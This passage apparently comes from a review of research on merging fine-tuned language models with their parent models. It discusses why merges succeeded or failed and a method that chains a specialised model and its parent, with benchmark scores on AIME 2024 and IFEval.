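The type of interpolation probably doesn't explain why merging worked here, since Harmon and colleagues also tried SLERP on the coder model and it did worse than plain averaging. They suspected that two models might be too few to merge, but Doll and colleagues also merged only two. Their other suggestion, that their specialised models had moved too far from the originals, is more plausible but untested, since neither group reports how far the weights moved. Some of the medical models may also have been easy to merge because they had changed little. For example,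 Qwen3-8B hardly improved on medical questions, and an AI judge rated its final answers slightly below the original's.

Tang and colleagues propose keeping both models and combining their answers. The specialised model answers first, and its parent then writes the final reply from the question and that answer. For the mathematics models, this gave 53.8% on AIME 2024, close to the specialised models' 56.0%, and 69.8% on IFEval, close to the parents' 71.3%. The method needs no access to the weights, so it avoids the risk of a failed merge, but every question requires running two models.
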